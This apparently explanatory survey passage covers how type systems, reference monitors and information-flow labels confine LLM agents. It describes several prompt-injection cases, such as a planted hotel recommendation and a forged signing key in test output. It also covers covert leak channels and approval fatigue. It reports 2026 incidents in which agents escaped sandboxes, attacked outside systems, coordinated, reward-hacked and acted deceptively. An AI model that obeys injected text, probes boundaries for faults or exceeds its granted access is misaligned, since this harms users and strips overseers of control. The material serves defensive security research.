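TACIT blocked all but one of 1,926 attacks. In the exception, a user asked the agent to book a hotel, and the reviews contained an attacker's recommendation for a different hotel. The agent booked the right hotel but included the recommendation when it quoted the reviews. AgentDojo counted this as a successful attack because the other hotel's name appeared in the answer. Odersky and colleagues see this as a flaw in the scoring, since their policy allows the agent to show public reviews to the user. The recommendation could still have misled a reader of the answer.

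TACIT's results here seem to come mostly from hiding the attacker's text from the model that plans the actions, rather than from pure functions. To pay a bill described in a hidden file, an agent has to call `sendMoney` inside `map`, because it can't take the account number out of the container. The published declaration of `sendMoney` requires no capability, and according to the agent's instructions, functions inside `map` can have side effects.

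Attacks on LACUNA succeeded in 7 of 949 trials with Gemini and 1 of 949 with o4-mini-high. Zhao and colleagues do not describe these cases individually. They say that LACUNA does not stop injected text from influencing the model and cannot block an attack that misuses a capability the task needs.

Odersky and colleagues describe TACIT's task completion rate as comparable to CaMeL's. That description is reasonable for banking, but with o4-mini-high, TACIT's rate was about 29 percentage points lower than CaMeL's on office tasks and 21 points lower on Slack tasks. With Gemini, CaMeL did far worse than TACIT on travel tasks.

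### What LACUNA's checks cost

Zhao and colleagues also tested LACUNA on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult questions that an agent answers by searching about 100,000 documents. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, LACUNA answered 27.1% correctly. The compiler rejected 8.6% of the model's code, which led to an average of 0.7 retries per question. The researchers conclude that the checks did not reduce accuracy, but did not run the same agent without them for comparison.

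The paper compares LACUNA with ordinary tool calls on τ²-bench, using 392 tasks and one attempt at each. The table gives the share of tasks solved.

| Setting | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, tool calls | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, LACUNA | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, tool calls | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, LACUNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 80.9% | 58.8% | 52.6% | 43.9% |
| Airline | 75.5% | 70.0% | 56.0% | 38.0% |
| Telecom | 100.0% | 88.6% | 15.8% | 14.9% |
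| Telecom workflow | 95.4% | 83.3% | 21.1% | 24.6% |
| Overall | 90.0% | 76.0% | 33.2% | 29.1% |

With DeepSeek, LACUNA failed 24% of tasks, compared with 10% for ordinary tool calls, although Zhao and colleagues describe the result as "on par".

TACIT had done slightly better than tool calls on the same benchmark, so writing Scala does not necessarily make an agent worse. LACUNA's code failed to compile much more often than TACIT's, though the experiments used different models and setups. In LACUNA, the compiler rejected 22.4% of the code DeepSeek wrote for retail tasks, while in TACIT only 1.6% of the snippets from an older DeepSeek model needed a retry. With Gemini, LACUNA's rejection rate ranged from 3.2% on retail tasks to 89% on telecom tasks. The compiler keeps rejected code from running, but a model that writes poor Scala also makes little progress. Zhao and colleagues suspect that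 models have seen too little Scala in training.

### Limits that the developers acknowledge

Neither system ensures that accepted code does what the user wanted. If the model in the balance example added 50 instead of subtracting it, the code would still type-check and run. The code may also use any capability it has been given, so a programmer who carelessly makes too many available at a gap weakens the protection.

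`Classified` keeps secrets from leaking but does not protect files from changes. TACIT lets a snippet wrap any text as classified and write it to a classified file, unless the operator forbids this. The later documentation warns that an agent could overwrite `.ssh/authorized_keys`, which determines who can log in to a computer remotely.

Secrets can also leak through timing. A function inside `map` could run for a long time if the first bit of a password is 1 and finish quickly if it is 0. The function is pure, so the compiler accepts it, but an observer who measures the delay learns the bit. At one bit per call, 128 calls would reveal a 128-bit key. Odersky and colleagues do not try to prevent such leaks.

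External commands are another gap, because programs started by a snippet run outside Scala's rules. If an operator allows the `python` command, for example, the agent can run Python code that the Scala compiler never checks. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific, safe commands and adding an ordinary sandbox. In LACUNA, safe mode is meant to prevent model-written code from starting programs directly. Zhao and colleagues recommend safe mode but do not build it into the basic system.

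Types also do not limit how long code runs or how much memory it uses. LACUNA relies on limits the user sets, such as a maximum depth for nested model calls. TACIT has an optional time limit, but a snippet stuck in a pure calculation can keep running in the background after the limit expires and block further output.

EPFL and the software company VirtusLab are now building an agent for continuous use on top of TACIT. In the conference talk abstract *Making the AI agents safe with Scala*, Biały and Warchoł (2026) mention public exercises in which people used advanced AI models to find exploits against TACIT.

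## Checking each tool call as it is made, and the harm permitted calls can do

TACIT and LACUNA check a whole piece of code before it runs. Many agents instead request one tool at a time, so the host can check each request when it arrives. The check can then take into account the exact arguments and what the agent has already read. The host works out what the call would affect and how, then compares this with a list of permissions that the model can't change. If a permission covers the call, the host runs it. Otherwise the host refuses the call, and the model may try something else. Security engineers call the code that does this a reference monitor.

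### A file read and a shell command in CapScope

Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, describe a reference monitor for coding agents called CapScope. They define a capability as a pair, Cap[*e*, φ], where *e* is a type of effect (reading a file, writing a file or executing a command) and φ is a predicate, a true-or-false test of a call's arguments. A capability covers a call if the call has effect *e* and its arguments pass φ. Unlike the capabilities in Hardy's or Miller's systems, these never reach the untrusted component. The model names a file or command with an ordinary string, and the host looks for a capability that covers the call.

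Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a login module's failing tests. Before the agent reads any files, a separate model call receives only the developer's request and the project's file names, and predicts which permissions the task needs. Ordinary code validates this prediction and freezes it as an upper limit for the whole task. Here, the limit allows the agent to read the project, write inside `src/`, run the tests with `pytest` and run a type checker.

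An orchestrating agent then delegates the test run to a "runner" and the edit to a "patcher". The runner gets two capabilities. It may read files inside `tests/`, and it may execute `pytest` and simple commands for reading and navigation. It then makes three requests:

1. `read("tests/test_auth.py")` has the effect of reading. The host resolves the path, including any `..` or symbolic links, and finds that it is inside `tests/`. It reads the file.
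2. `bash("pytest tests/test_auth.py")` has the effect of executing. The host splits the command into words, finds `pytest` at the start and runs it. It would have refused `pytest && curl example.com`, because it checks each part of a compound command and no capability covers `curl`.
3. The test output contains an attacker's message, which says that the signing key has changed and gives a new one. The runner obeys and asks to write it to `src/auth/keys.py`. The runner has no capability for writing, so the host refuses.

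With that key in place, the attacker could have forged login tokens. CapScope blocks the attack because the agent that read the message is not the one allowed to edit the code. A list of forbidden commands would not have stopped the attack, because the target is an ordinary source file, and neither would a single policy for the whole task, because the repair requires writing in `src/`.

The second request is less safe than it looks because `pytest` loads and runs the project's own code, and CapScope does not check what that code does. An attacker who can plant a test file that prints a message may also be able to plant one that overwrites the key directly. The permitted reading commands, such as `grep`, can also inspect files outside `tests/`. Bouras and colleagues therefore say that the agent still needs a process sandbox.

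The test of CapScope used five small Python repairs and the model qwen3.5-flash. Instructions were hidden in five places, including a README file, a source comment and the test output, and each combination of repair and hiding place was run three times. The table compares four ways of granting permissions, with 75 runs each.

| Permissions | Attacks that took effect | Successful repairs | Mean time |
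|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 | 72 | 145 s |
| One fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 s |
| One policy for each task | 33 | 68 | 194 s |
| CapScope, with a policy for each agent | 3 | 68 | 316 s |

The model proposed the attacker's action in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs, so the permissions, rather than the model's caution, mostly explain why few attacks succeeded. All three successful attacks came through `AGENTS.md`, an instruction file the agent loads automatically. According to Bouras and colleagues, such attacks can succeed because a grant is wider than the subtask needs, or because the injected text changes how the orchestrator describes a subtask, so that the host grants what the attacker wanted.

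A missing permission in the task's upper limit caused only two of the seven failed repairs. In two others, the runner proposed the correct edit, but the orchestrator did not pass it to the patcher. The remaining three ended with passing tests but ran out of time. Some of the extra time went to the model repeating the attacker's request after a refusal, which happened in 27 of the 34 runs.

### Adding the origin of the data

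CapScope does not consider where an argument came from. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can matter, using the example of a mail "skill", a reusable package of code and written instructions for an agent. The code always calls `send_email(body)`. The instructions tell the model to fill in a fixed template in the harmless version, and to copy a password into the body in the malicious one. A reviewer who examines only the code and interface cannot tell the versions apart, because both are identical. The difference appears when the model proposes an actual email.

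PACE therefore keeps a record of the values an agent has received and where each came from. When the model proposes a call, the host freezes the arguments and looks for them in this record. It also searches for protected values in a fixed set of encodings, but it can miss a secret that the model has paraphrased, translated or split up. It then runs two checks:

- The path check looks for a recorded route from protected or untrusted data to an unsafe effect. If it finds one, it proposes a way to cut the route, usually by blocking the call.
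- The effect check compares everything the call would do with permissions derived from the user's request. These can limit the target, the arguments, the total budget and how long the permission lasts.

A third part, which the paper calls boundary adaptation, adjusts how the system handles calls at execution so that it refuses fewer of them.

To measure how much each part contributes, the researchers ran 1,167 test cases with Qwen-3.8-27B under all eight combinations of the three parts. The table shows results for five of these combinations on three benchmarks for agents under attack. For AgentDojo and AgentDyn, it also gives the share of ordinary tasks completed.

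| Parts in use | AgentDojo: attacks, tasks | AgentDyn: attacks, tasks | PASB: attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4%, 76.8% | 25.0%, 66.7% | 41.4% |
| Path check | 0%, 13.6% | 0%, 0% | 31.0% |
| Effect check | 0%, 64.6% | 1.7%, 36.7% | 0% |
| Effect check and adaptation | 0%, 66.2% | 0%, 31.7% | 0% |
| All three | 0%, 67.2% | 0%, 33.3% | 0% |

On AgentDojo and AgentDyn, the path check alone stopped every attack but also most or all of the useful work. Li and colleagues credit the effect check with most of the security and boundary adaptation with preventing needless refusals. On another benchmark, MCPTox, the refusal rate was 99.3% with the effect check alone and 1.6% with adaptation added. Adding the path check to the other two parts affected security only on WASP, a benchmark for web agents that, judging by the percentages, has about a dozen cases of each type. The evidence for tracking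 where data came from is therefore much weaker than the evidence for checking effects.

Li and colleagues also tested the complete system on eight full benchmarks with three models. The system had the lowest rate of successful attacks in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. One type of attack in the InjecAgent benchmark still succeeded 30.8% of the time with gpt-5.6-luna.

The proofs for PACE cover a stricter version than the one tested. In the tested version, if the path check blocks a call but the effect check approves it, the host can restore the call. This recovers useful work, but restored calls are not covered by the proof that no recorded route leads from protected data to an unsafe effect.

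### Labels for trust and secrecy

FIDES, the agent by Costa and colleagues, uses simpler rules to track where data came from. Every value has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label that lists who may read it. When the agent combines values, the result keeps the restrictions of all of them. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. A model's reply gets the combined labels of everything the model read, because the host cannot determine which parts influenced the reply.

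The host uses these labels to enforce two rules. It permits a call with serious consequences only if the call's arguments and the decision to make it depend on trusted data alone. It permits a message only if every recipient may read all the data used to produce it. A policy can relax the first rule for particular arguments, such as the text of a message.

An ordinary agent loses much of its usefulness under these rules, because once one untrusted email is in its context, they block every later action that has serious consequences. With the older model GPT-4o, the rules reduced the share of banking tasks the agent completed from 98.8% to 37.5%. FIDES completed 52.5% because it keeps untrusted text out of the main model's context.

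The next table shows what each system gained in security and lost in completed tasks. The tests used different models and attacks, so only the figures within a row are comparable. For PACE on AgentDojo, the attack figures are for the most successful type of attack. For FIDES, the task figures are unweighted averages over AgentDojo's four settings, and both "without" figures are for an ordinary agent.

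| System and test | Successful attacks, without and with | Tasks completed, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| CapScope, Python repairs | 62.7%, 4.0% | 96.0%, 90.7% |
| PACE, AgentDojo, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8%, 5.1% | 75.7%, 75.3% |
| PACE, AgentDojo, gpt-5.6-luna | 100%, 8.1% | 73.8%, 72.1% |
| PACE, AgentDyn cases from the ablation | 25.0%, 0% | 66.7%, 33.3% |
| FIDES, AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 152 attacks, 0 attacks | 84.3%, 50.0% |

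How much PACE reduces task completion depends heavily on the choice of tasks. The completion rate fell by at most three percentage points on any full benchmark, including AgentDyn, but on the AgentDyn cases used in the ablation, PACE completed only half as many tasks as an undefended agent. Many of FIDES's failures were by design. For example, some banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules forbid.

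### Image decoders and JavaScript engines

A call can pass all of these checks and still be harmful. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) distinguish "authorization security" (no forbidden action takes place) from overall safety. If a user is allowed to send emails, their agent can send a harmful one without breaking any rule. They argue that strict enforcement outside the model is necessary for safety but not sufficient.

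How much harm permitted calls can do depends on how much authority the component needs. An image decoder needs very little, so a sandboxed one can at worst corrupt an image. A JavaScript engine needs so much that Narayan and colleagues saw little point in sandboxing it.

A model that reads a product review and returns a score from 0 to 10 is like the image decoder, since an attacker who controls it can only distort the score. CapScope's patcher is closer to the JavaScript engine. It writes code that other people will run, so an attacker who controls it can put a backdoor in any file under `src/` using only permitted calls.

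*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) compares agents with browsers in a similar way. Browser developers follow a "Rule of 2", under which a component may have at most two of three properties: exposure to untrusted data, an unsafe implementation, and high privilege. A typical agent reads untrusted data and can use all of its tools at any time. If a model that may obey injected text counts as an unsafe implementation, the agent has all three.

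Kim and colleagues split the agent in two, so that the part that reads untrusted data has fewer privileges. On AgentDojo, this raised the share of tasks completed securely from 27.8% to 55.7%. They also describe a case that needs no hidden instructions. A user asks an agent to find and follow a program's installation guide, and the agent finds a fake guide. Following it, as the user asked, would install malware.

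Costa and colleagues draw a distinction that helps sort tasks into the two groups. In a data-independent task, the user's request determines which tools the agent has to call. Sending the three latest emails to a colleague is an example, because the steps are the same whatever the emails contain. In a data-dependent task, the agent's steps depend on text it has to read first, so whoever wrote that text legitimately influences its actions. Web pages have the same kind of influence on a JavaScript engine. Only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks are data-dependent, compared with 44% of its banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks.

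By this measure, a host can confine an agent in most of the office tasks roughly as Firefox confines a decoder, although an attacker may still control the text of a message. The host can do so much less often in banking, where mistakes also cost more.

### Permitted calls that add up to harm

CapScope checks each call separately, so an agent can still move data with a permitted read followed by a permitted write. Safe-Tcl limited each script to one policy to prevent such combinations.

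Repeated calls of a single kind can also add up to harm. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tests a rule that requires the user to approve large payments. An attack that split one payment into small pieces always succeeded when the host checked only individual amounts, and always failed when the host also limited the total over a period.

To enforce such a limit, the host has to keep a record of earlier calls. *Agenra* (2026) describes a language for rules of this kind, with quotas that are tracked across calls. By default, code with machine-checked proofs determines whether a call follows the rules. The proofs assume that the host handles one call at a time and that the application's developers have described each tool's effects correctly. A call counts against its quota even if the tool fails, because the host may be unable to determine whether the action took effect.

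A quota works only if someone has identified the quantity to limit, such as the total paid to new recipients. It's harder to write a limit for an agent that does too much. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, participants described agents that stayed within their permissions but went beyond the task. When a user denies a request, an agent usually looks for another way to reach its goal. This helps if the user objected only to that step, but not if they objected to the goal.

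### Leaks through permitted outputs

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked what a program can still do after the operating system has blocked all unauthorised access. In his example, a customer gives confidential data to a service that somebody else owns. The service can harm the customer by doing its job badly or by passing the data to its owner. Bad work shows up in wrong results, but a leak usually leaves no evidence.

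Lampson divides the possible routes for a leak into three groups:

- Storage channels are places that the service can write to and another program can read, such as a temporary file.
- Legitimate channels are outputs that the service needs for its work. The owner has to receive a copy of the customer's bill, for instance, so the service can hide data in the exact amount.
- Covert channels were never meant to carry information. The service can vary how heavily it uses the processor, and another program can measure the effect on its own speed.

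If a bill can plausibly be any whole-dollar amount from $1,000 to $2,023, it has 1,024 possible values and can carry 10 bits.

Agents have channels of all three kinds. They write to files and long-term memory, their work requires them to send emails and search queries, and observers may be able to see when they act. Li and colleagues note that PACE's refusals can also carry information if an outsider can see them. FIDES prevents an agent from copying secret data into a message to the wrong person, but someone who sees which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still infer part of the secret.

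Total isolation, in which the service may not call any other program, would close these channels, but Lampson considered it impractical. He proposed "masking", in which the customer determines everything that goes through a channel. For example, the customer could calculate the bill from published prices, and the service could only accept or reject it. An agent's host could do the same by sending only messages whose recipient and wording the user has fixed, but people often use an agent because they want it to write the message.

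Researchers disagree about how strictly an agent's host should protect secrets. The strongest common standard is noninterference, under which changing the secret data must not change anything an outsider can observe. Costa and colleagues rejected it as too restrictive because it would essentially forbid an agent from taking any publicly visible action after reading a secret. Garby and Gordon (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, nevertheless proved a version of it for a small programming language in which developers can write agents. Their machine-checked proof covers the program that runs these agents and calls the model. The theorem allows for the randomness of models but does not cover leaks through whether a program finishes. Developers also still face the conflict that Costa and colleagues describe, and have to decide which exceptions to noninterference a useful agent needs.

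Lampson's less demanding alternative was to accept some leakage and limit how much information a channel can carry. Schroeder de Witt (2026) objects in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that this does not limit the harm a leak can do. An ordinary program has no reason to choose the most damaging part of a record, but a component that reasons about its output may choose it, and one bit is enough to reveal whether a person has a particular diagnosis.

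### When people stop reading the prompts

A host can ask the user about any call its rules do not settle, but people tend to pay less attention the more often they have to approve something. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not show that users are careless.

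Hyrax reports a more informative test, in which Anthropic's human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall over time. Anthropic has a commercial interest in letting its agent run with fewer interruptions. The classifier also let about one in nine of the commands through, and unlike CapScope's predicates, it gives no guarantee about any particular command.

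Even an attentive user would find some approval prompts hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents that damaged users' files. Human review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

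Asking users for approval less often is not enough. *Approve What, Exactly?* simulated users who become fatigued and more likely to approve with each prompt. When the host asked only about payment amounts and new recipients, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, mostly through actions that the host now allowed without asking. The exact figures depend on the assumed rate of fatigue.

### Narrower tasks and rules that a program can check

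A host can reduce the harm from permitted calls by giving an agent less authority at any one time. In the CapScope experiment, changing from one policy per task to one per agent reduced successful attacks from 33 to 3, with the same number of successful repairs. Each agent handles one phase of the work, so its policy in effect sets the permissions for that phase. This division helps most when the phase that reads untrusted text does not need to change anything important.

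Phases may also give people a better point to intervene. Hyrax reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users evidently read the plans, though they may reject many of them for reasons unrelated to security.

Some data-dependent tasks also become safer when a developer divides them up. Costa and colleagues describe an agent that checks three emails for a meeting request and creates a calendar entry if it finds one. In FIDES, a quarantined model reads the emails and answers only yes or no. If the answer is yes, the main model asks for the meeting's details and passes them to the calendar by name, without reading them. An attacker can create an unwanted meeting with false details but cannot make the agent send an email or delete a file.

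Permitted calls are easiest to keep safe when a program can test whether an action is harmful. Shielded reinforcement learning relies on such a test. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. A shield is a separate program that checks each action and blocks or replaces any that would break a safety rule. Suppose a system learns to control a pump that adds at most 10 litres per step to a 100-litre tank. The shield switches the pump off whenever the tank holds more than 90 litres. The tank then cannot overflow, whatever the system has learned, as long as the level sensor works and nothing else fills the tank.

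CapScope's patcher works in a domain without such a rule. The host can restrict it to one file and run the project's tests on the result, but code that passes can still contain a backdoor.

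## What changes when the wrapped component adapts

Unlike a C library, a model can respond to a refusal or an error message by trying something else, and its developers can retrain it. The stronger methods for confining libraries could still work for models, because they don't depend on the library behaving predictably.

### Boundaries that assume a hostile component

Narayan and colleagues designed RLBox for a library that already runs an attacker's code. Schuermann and colleagues also aim to keep Rust programs sound when the foreign code is hostile. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* treats the cloud model behind TACIT as "potentially byzantine", a term from distributed computing for a component that may do anything, including cooperate fully with an attacker.

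If such a boundary is sound, adapting gives the component no advantage. The guarantee has the form

for every behaviour *b* of the component, the host stays safe

and a component that adapts only replaces one *b* with another. The proof about LFI's verifier has this form, since it covers the permitted instructions in any order.

Omniglot gets a similar result without proving anything about the library. Schuermann and colleagues argue that a host can check each execution as it happens instead of reasoning about all possible executions in advance. If a function returns a valid Boolean a thousand times and then returns 2, the wrapper rejects the 2, just as it would have on the first call.

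TACIT's rules also hold over a whole conversation. A file capability from one turn expires before the next, and a classified value stays classified. The model can learn from every compiler error without gaining new permissions.

Odersky and colleagues consider the objection that treating agents as attackers is too strict, because leading models already resist many prompt injections. They reply that some injections still work. They also expect organisations to run hundreds or thousands of agents with little supervision, so that even simple mistakes are likely to lead to serious vulnerabilities.

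### The assumptions behind each guarantee

All of these guarantees are conditional. For each system, the table lists the assumptions about the component, what must be correct for the guarantee to hold, and what the guarantee does not cover.

| System | The component may | What must be correct | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLBox | Run an attacker's code | The isolation mechanism and every validator | Side channels |
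| Omniglot, strong runtime | Do anything | Memory isolation, control over when the library runs, Omniglot and its binding generator, the Rust compiler, any `unsafe` host code | Side channels, wrong results |
| Omniglot, weak runtime | Contain bugs, but not try to get around the isolation | The same, and the developers' trust in the library | Side channels, wrong results |
| TACIT | Do anything | The Scala compiler, TACIT's library, the runtime, the local model if there is one | Side channels, external commands, wrong results |

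Adaptation matters when one of these assumptions is false. For example, the Rust wrapper for snappy never compares the length the library returns with the size of the buffer. A correct copy of snappy never returns a length larger than the buffer, so programs can use the wrapper for years without harm. But a component that tried different lengths would soon find one that made the host read past the end of the buffer.

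Some assumptions are hard even to list. Rust has no complete formal definition of undefined behaviour, so Schuermann and colleagues designed Omniglot around the rules known so far. TACIT's function for querying the local model is safe only if the service behind it keeps no state between requests, and the compiler cannot check this.

The comparison between libraries and models fails most clearly for the weak runtime, which protects the host only if the library does not use certain system calls. A developer can justify trusting the library by reading its code, and that inspection stays valid until the next version. A deployed model's weights are also fixed, but nobody can read them and work out what the model will do with text it has not seen before.

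A native library also normally becomes hostile only when somebody attacks it, whereas an agent may work against its boundary because its task is hard. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found (2026) that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to appear to have completed them. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. A host can't safely treat an agent that may work against its boundary as merely buggy, even if no attacker can reach it.

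### What failed in the 2026 incidents

Several organisations reported in 2026 that AI agents had acted outside the limits their operators intended. The reports differ on whether the fault lay in the boundary's design, its configuration or the authority people had granted.

In July, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a shared internal service, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

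The design failed in this case. As METR understands it, nobody had designed the shared service to keep its users apart, so the boundary depended on a separation that the service did not provide. According to OpenAI's technical report, the service also had a previously unknown flaw, and agents had already used the service to communicate in May. The agents may also have been granted too much authority. A security specialist told The Stack that their access to a caching service was "entirely unnecessary".

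METR's account has limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They did not try to confirm OpenAI's own report.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened with the intended isolation. The instructions also did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

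Anthropic blames the models' behavior as well as the setup. It found that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It had earlier described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but now says it relied too much on the models' own statements about what they believed.

*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an incident in which the problem was access that agents had been granted. AISI staff had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. In a small number of runs, the agents used it against real systems, which they could do without breaking any boundary. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts this deliberate access with the accidental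 access in its own tests. AISI paused its riskiest tests, then tightened its controls on internet access and began to monitor tests as they run.

Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that on September 20, an agent in training at OpenAI reached the internet through a gap in its sandbox's network filtering. The article does not make clear whether the gap came from the filter's design or its settings. Monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful contact, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

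### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out safeguards for three stages. The company contains models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when its own staff use them, and adds protections against misuse and misalignment when it releases them. Other documents give more detail:

- **Design.** OpenAI reconfigured its research systems to remove shared services that might be vulnerable, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It is also separating its networks so that an agent that takes over one job does not automatically get wider access.
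- **Configuration.** OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) describes offline environments for training and testing.
- **Authority.** The company reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that remain in force when nobody needs them.
- **Response.** OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It also halts the output if the system itself goes down.

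Campus Technology adds that one requirement now covers software that a model's output could compromise when processed. Firefox had the same problem with the values libjpeg returned.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls safety cases a long-term aim, because each new level of capability makes models' behaviour more complex. A developer writing a safety case for a sandbox would have to state the assumptions the sandbox depends on.

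Researchers doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Anthropic likewise calls secure infrastructure only one of several necessary layers, although it believes proper isolation would have prevented its own four incidents. These views are compatible because a sound boundary can hold against any agent, but an organisation that runs thousands of environments will sometimes set up a boundary wrongly.

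### Rare faults and repeated attempts

Suppose a boundary has a fault that appears with only one of the 10,000 combinations of four settings, each with ten possible values. An ordinary library may keep using the same few combinations and never trigger the fault. A component that tries every combination will find it within 10,000 calls. If the host's replies reveal whether each individual setting is right, the component can find the settings one by one in at most 40 calls.

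Compiler errors and refusals can be replies of this kind. They are harmless if the boundary has no fault, but they can make an existing fault much easier to find.

A long record without failures is therefore weak evidence that a boundary will withstand search. If *n* independent trials produce no failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. TACIT's classified containers leaked nothing in 131 trials with each model, but those trials alone only rule out leak rates above about 2.3% at that confidence level, and only under similar conditions. TACIT's type rules support a much stronger claim because they do not depend on which attacks the researchers thought of.

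Anthropic's figures show how much a failure rate depends on the conditions. In its first review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, Anthropic found three incidents, or one per 47,000 runs. This search missed some relevant records, which contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million records of many kinds and found no others as serious. The four incidents amount to one per 120 million records.

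Neither rate predicts what happens when a model faces the same situation again. Anthropic built a simulated test with a similar misconfiguration and no solution within the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts. Two newer models did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic is cautious about these results because the models said, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation.

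A single observation can also mislead. In one of the real incidents, the model stopped its attack when it realised the systems were real. When Anthropic restarted the model from earlier points in the same run, it usually continued the attack.

Search also exposes faults in the bindings around ordinary libraries, as Momeu and Sen's agents showed with Rust. Human attackers have always looked for such faults, and RLBox's attacker model accounts for them. Now the wrapped component can search for these faults itself, on every run and with little effort.

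### Training on the result of a check

If developers score a model during training with the same check the host uses to reject bad results, the model may learn to produce whatever passes, whether or not it is right. This is called reward hacking. Training can therefore make the errors that the check misses more common, whereas a library does not change in response to its validator.

Retries have a similar effect without any training. Suppose a check catches 98% of wrong answers, and a model has a task it cannot solve. Its first answer has a 2% chance of passing. If the host lets it try 50 times and the attempts are independent, the chance that a wrong answer passes is

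1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

LACUNA limits the number of retries, which also limits this effect.

Something similar happened in the July incident. OpenAI had unknowingly given many of the agents impossible tasks, which they could pass only if the automated scorer accepted a false result. METR concluded that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They also spent much of their effort on a check that, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never built.

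There is less evidence that training caused the behaviour in Anthropic's incidents. The company says reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance, and it is removing training tasks that encourage misconduct. But it found no single cause for Claude Mythos 5's biased reasoning, which did not become more frequent during training.

### Several components at once

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, and one of them set up the main channel that the others used. More than 50 agents joined it within a few hours. If each of 20,000 agents has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a fault, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. Once agents can communicate, the others don't have to find the fault themselves.

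Limiting each agent's attempts does not limit what a group can learn. METR reports that the agents together reached results none could have reached alone. Some risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments, because the information would help the others.

Narayan and colleagues faced a related problem in deciding how many sandboxes Firefox needed. If several libraries share a sandbox, an attacker can get in through the least secure library and then use the powers of the most capable one. For example, a bug in an audio decoder could let the attacker alter the JavaScript that zlib decompresses. Separate sandboxes prevent this only if the components inside have no other way to reach each other, an assumption that failed at OpenAI.

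TACIT could in principle treat a channel between agents as a capability, so that an agent without it could not send messages to others. An agent could also pass some of its own capabilities to a helper, and the compiler would reject any code from the helper that needed capabilities beyond those. Odersky and colleagues have not yet fully tested this with several agents.

### Models that write the boundary

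Models now write much of the code in many programs, including some of the boundary code. If a model writes an RLBox validator, a binding generator or a set of tool declarations, its mistakes become part of the trusted base.

Odersky and colleagues suggest that agents can help write the Scala declarations of an application's tools. They consider this acceptable because people review the declarations before the agent runs. In their customer service tests, the declarations for each setting came to a few hundred lines, which a person can read. But the compiler can't detect when a declaration leaves out a capability it should require, as TACIT's own declaration of `sendMoney` does.

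How much model-written code a host must trust depends on the host's language. In Omniglot, host code in safe Rust doesn't need to be trusted, because the compiler prevents it from breaking Omniglot's rules. A model could write thousands of lines of Rust host code, and only the parts marked `unsafe` would have to be trusted for memory safety. RLBox offers less protection, because any C++ code in the host can bypass its types.

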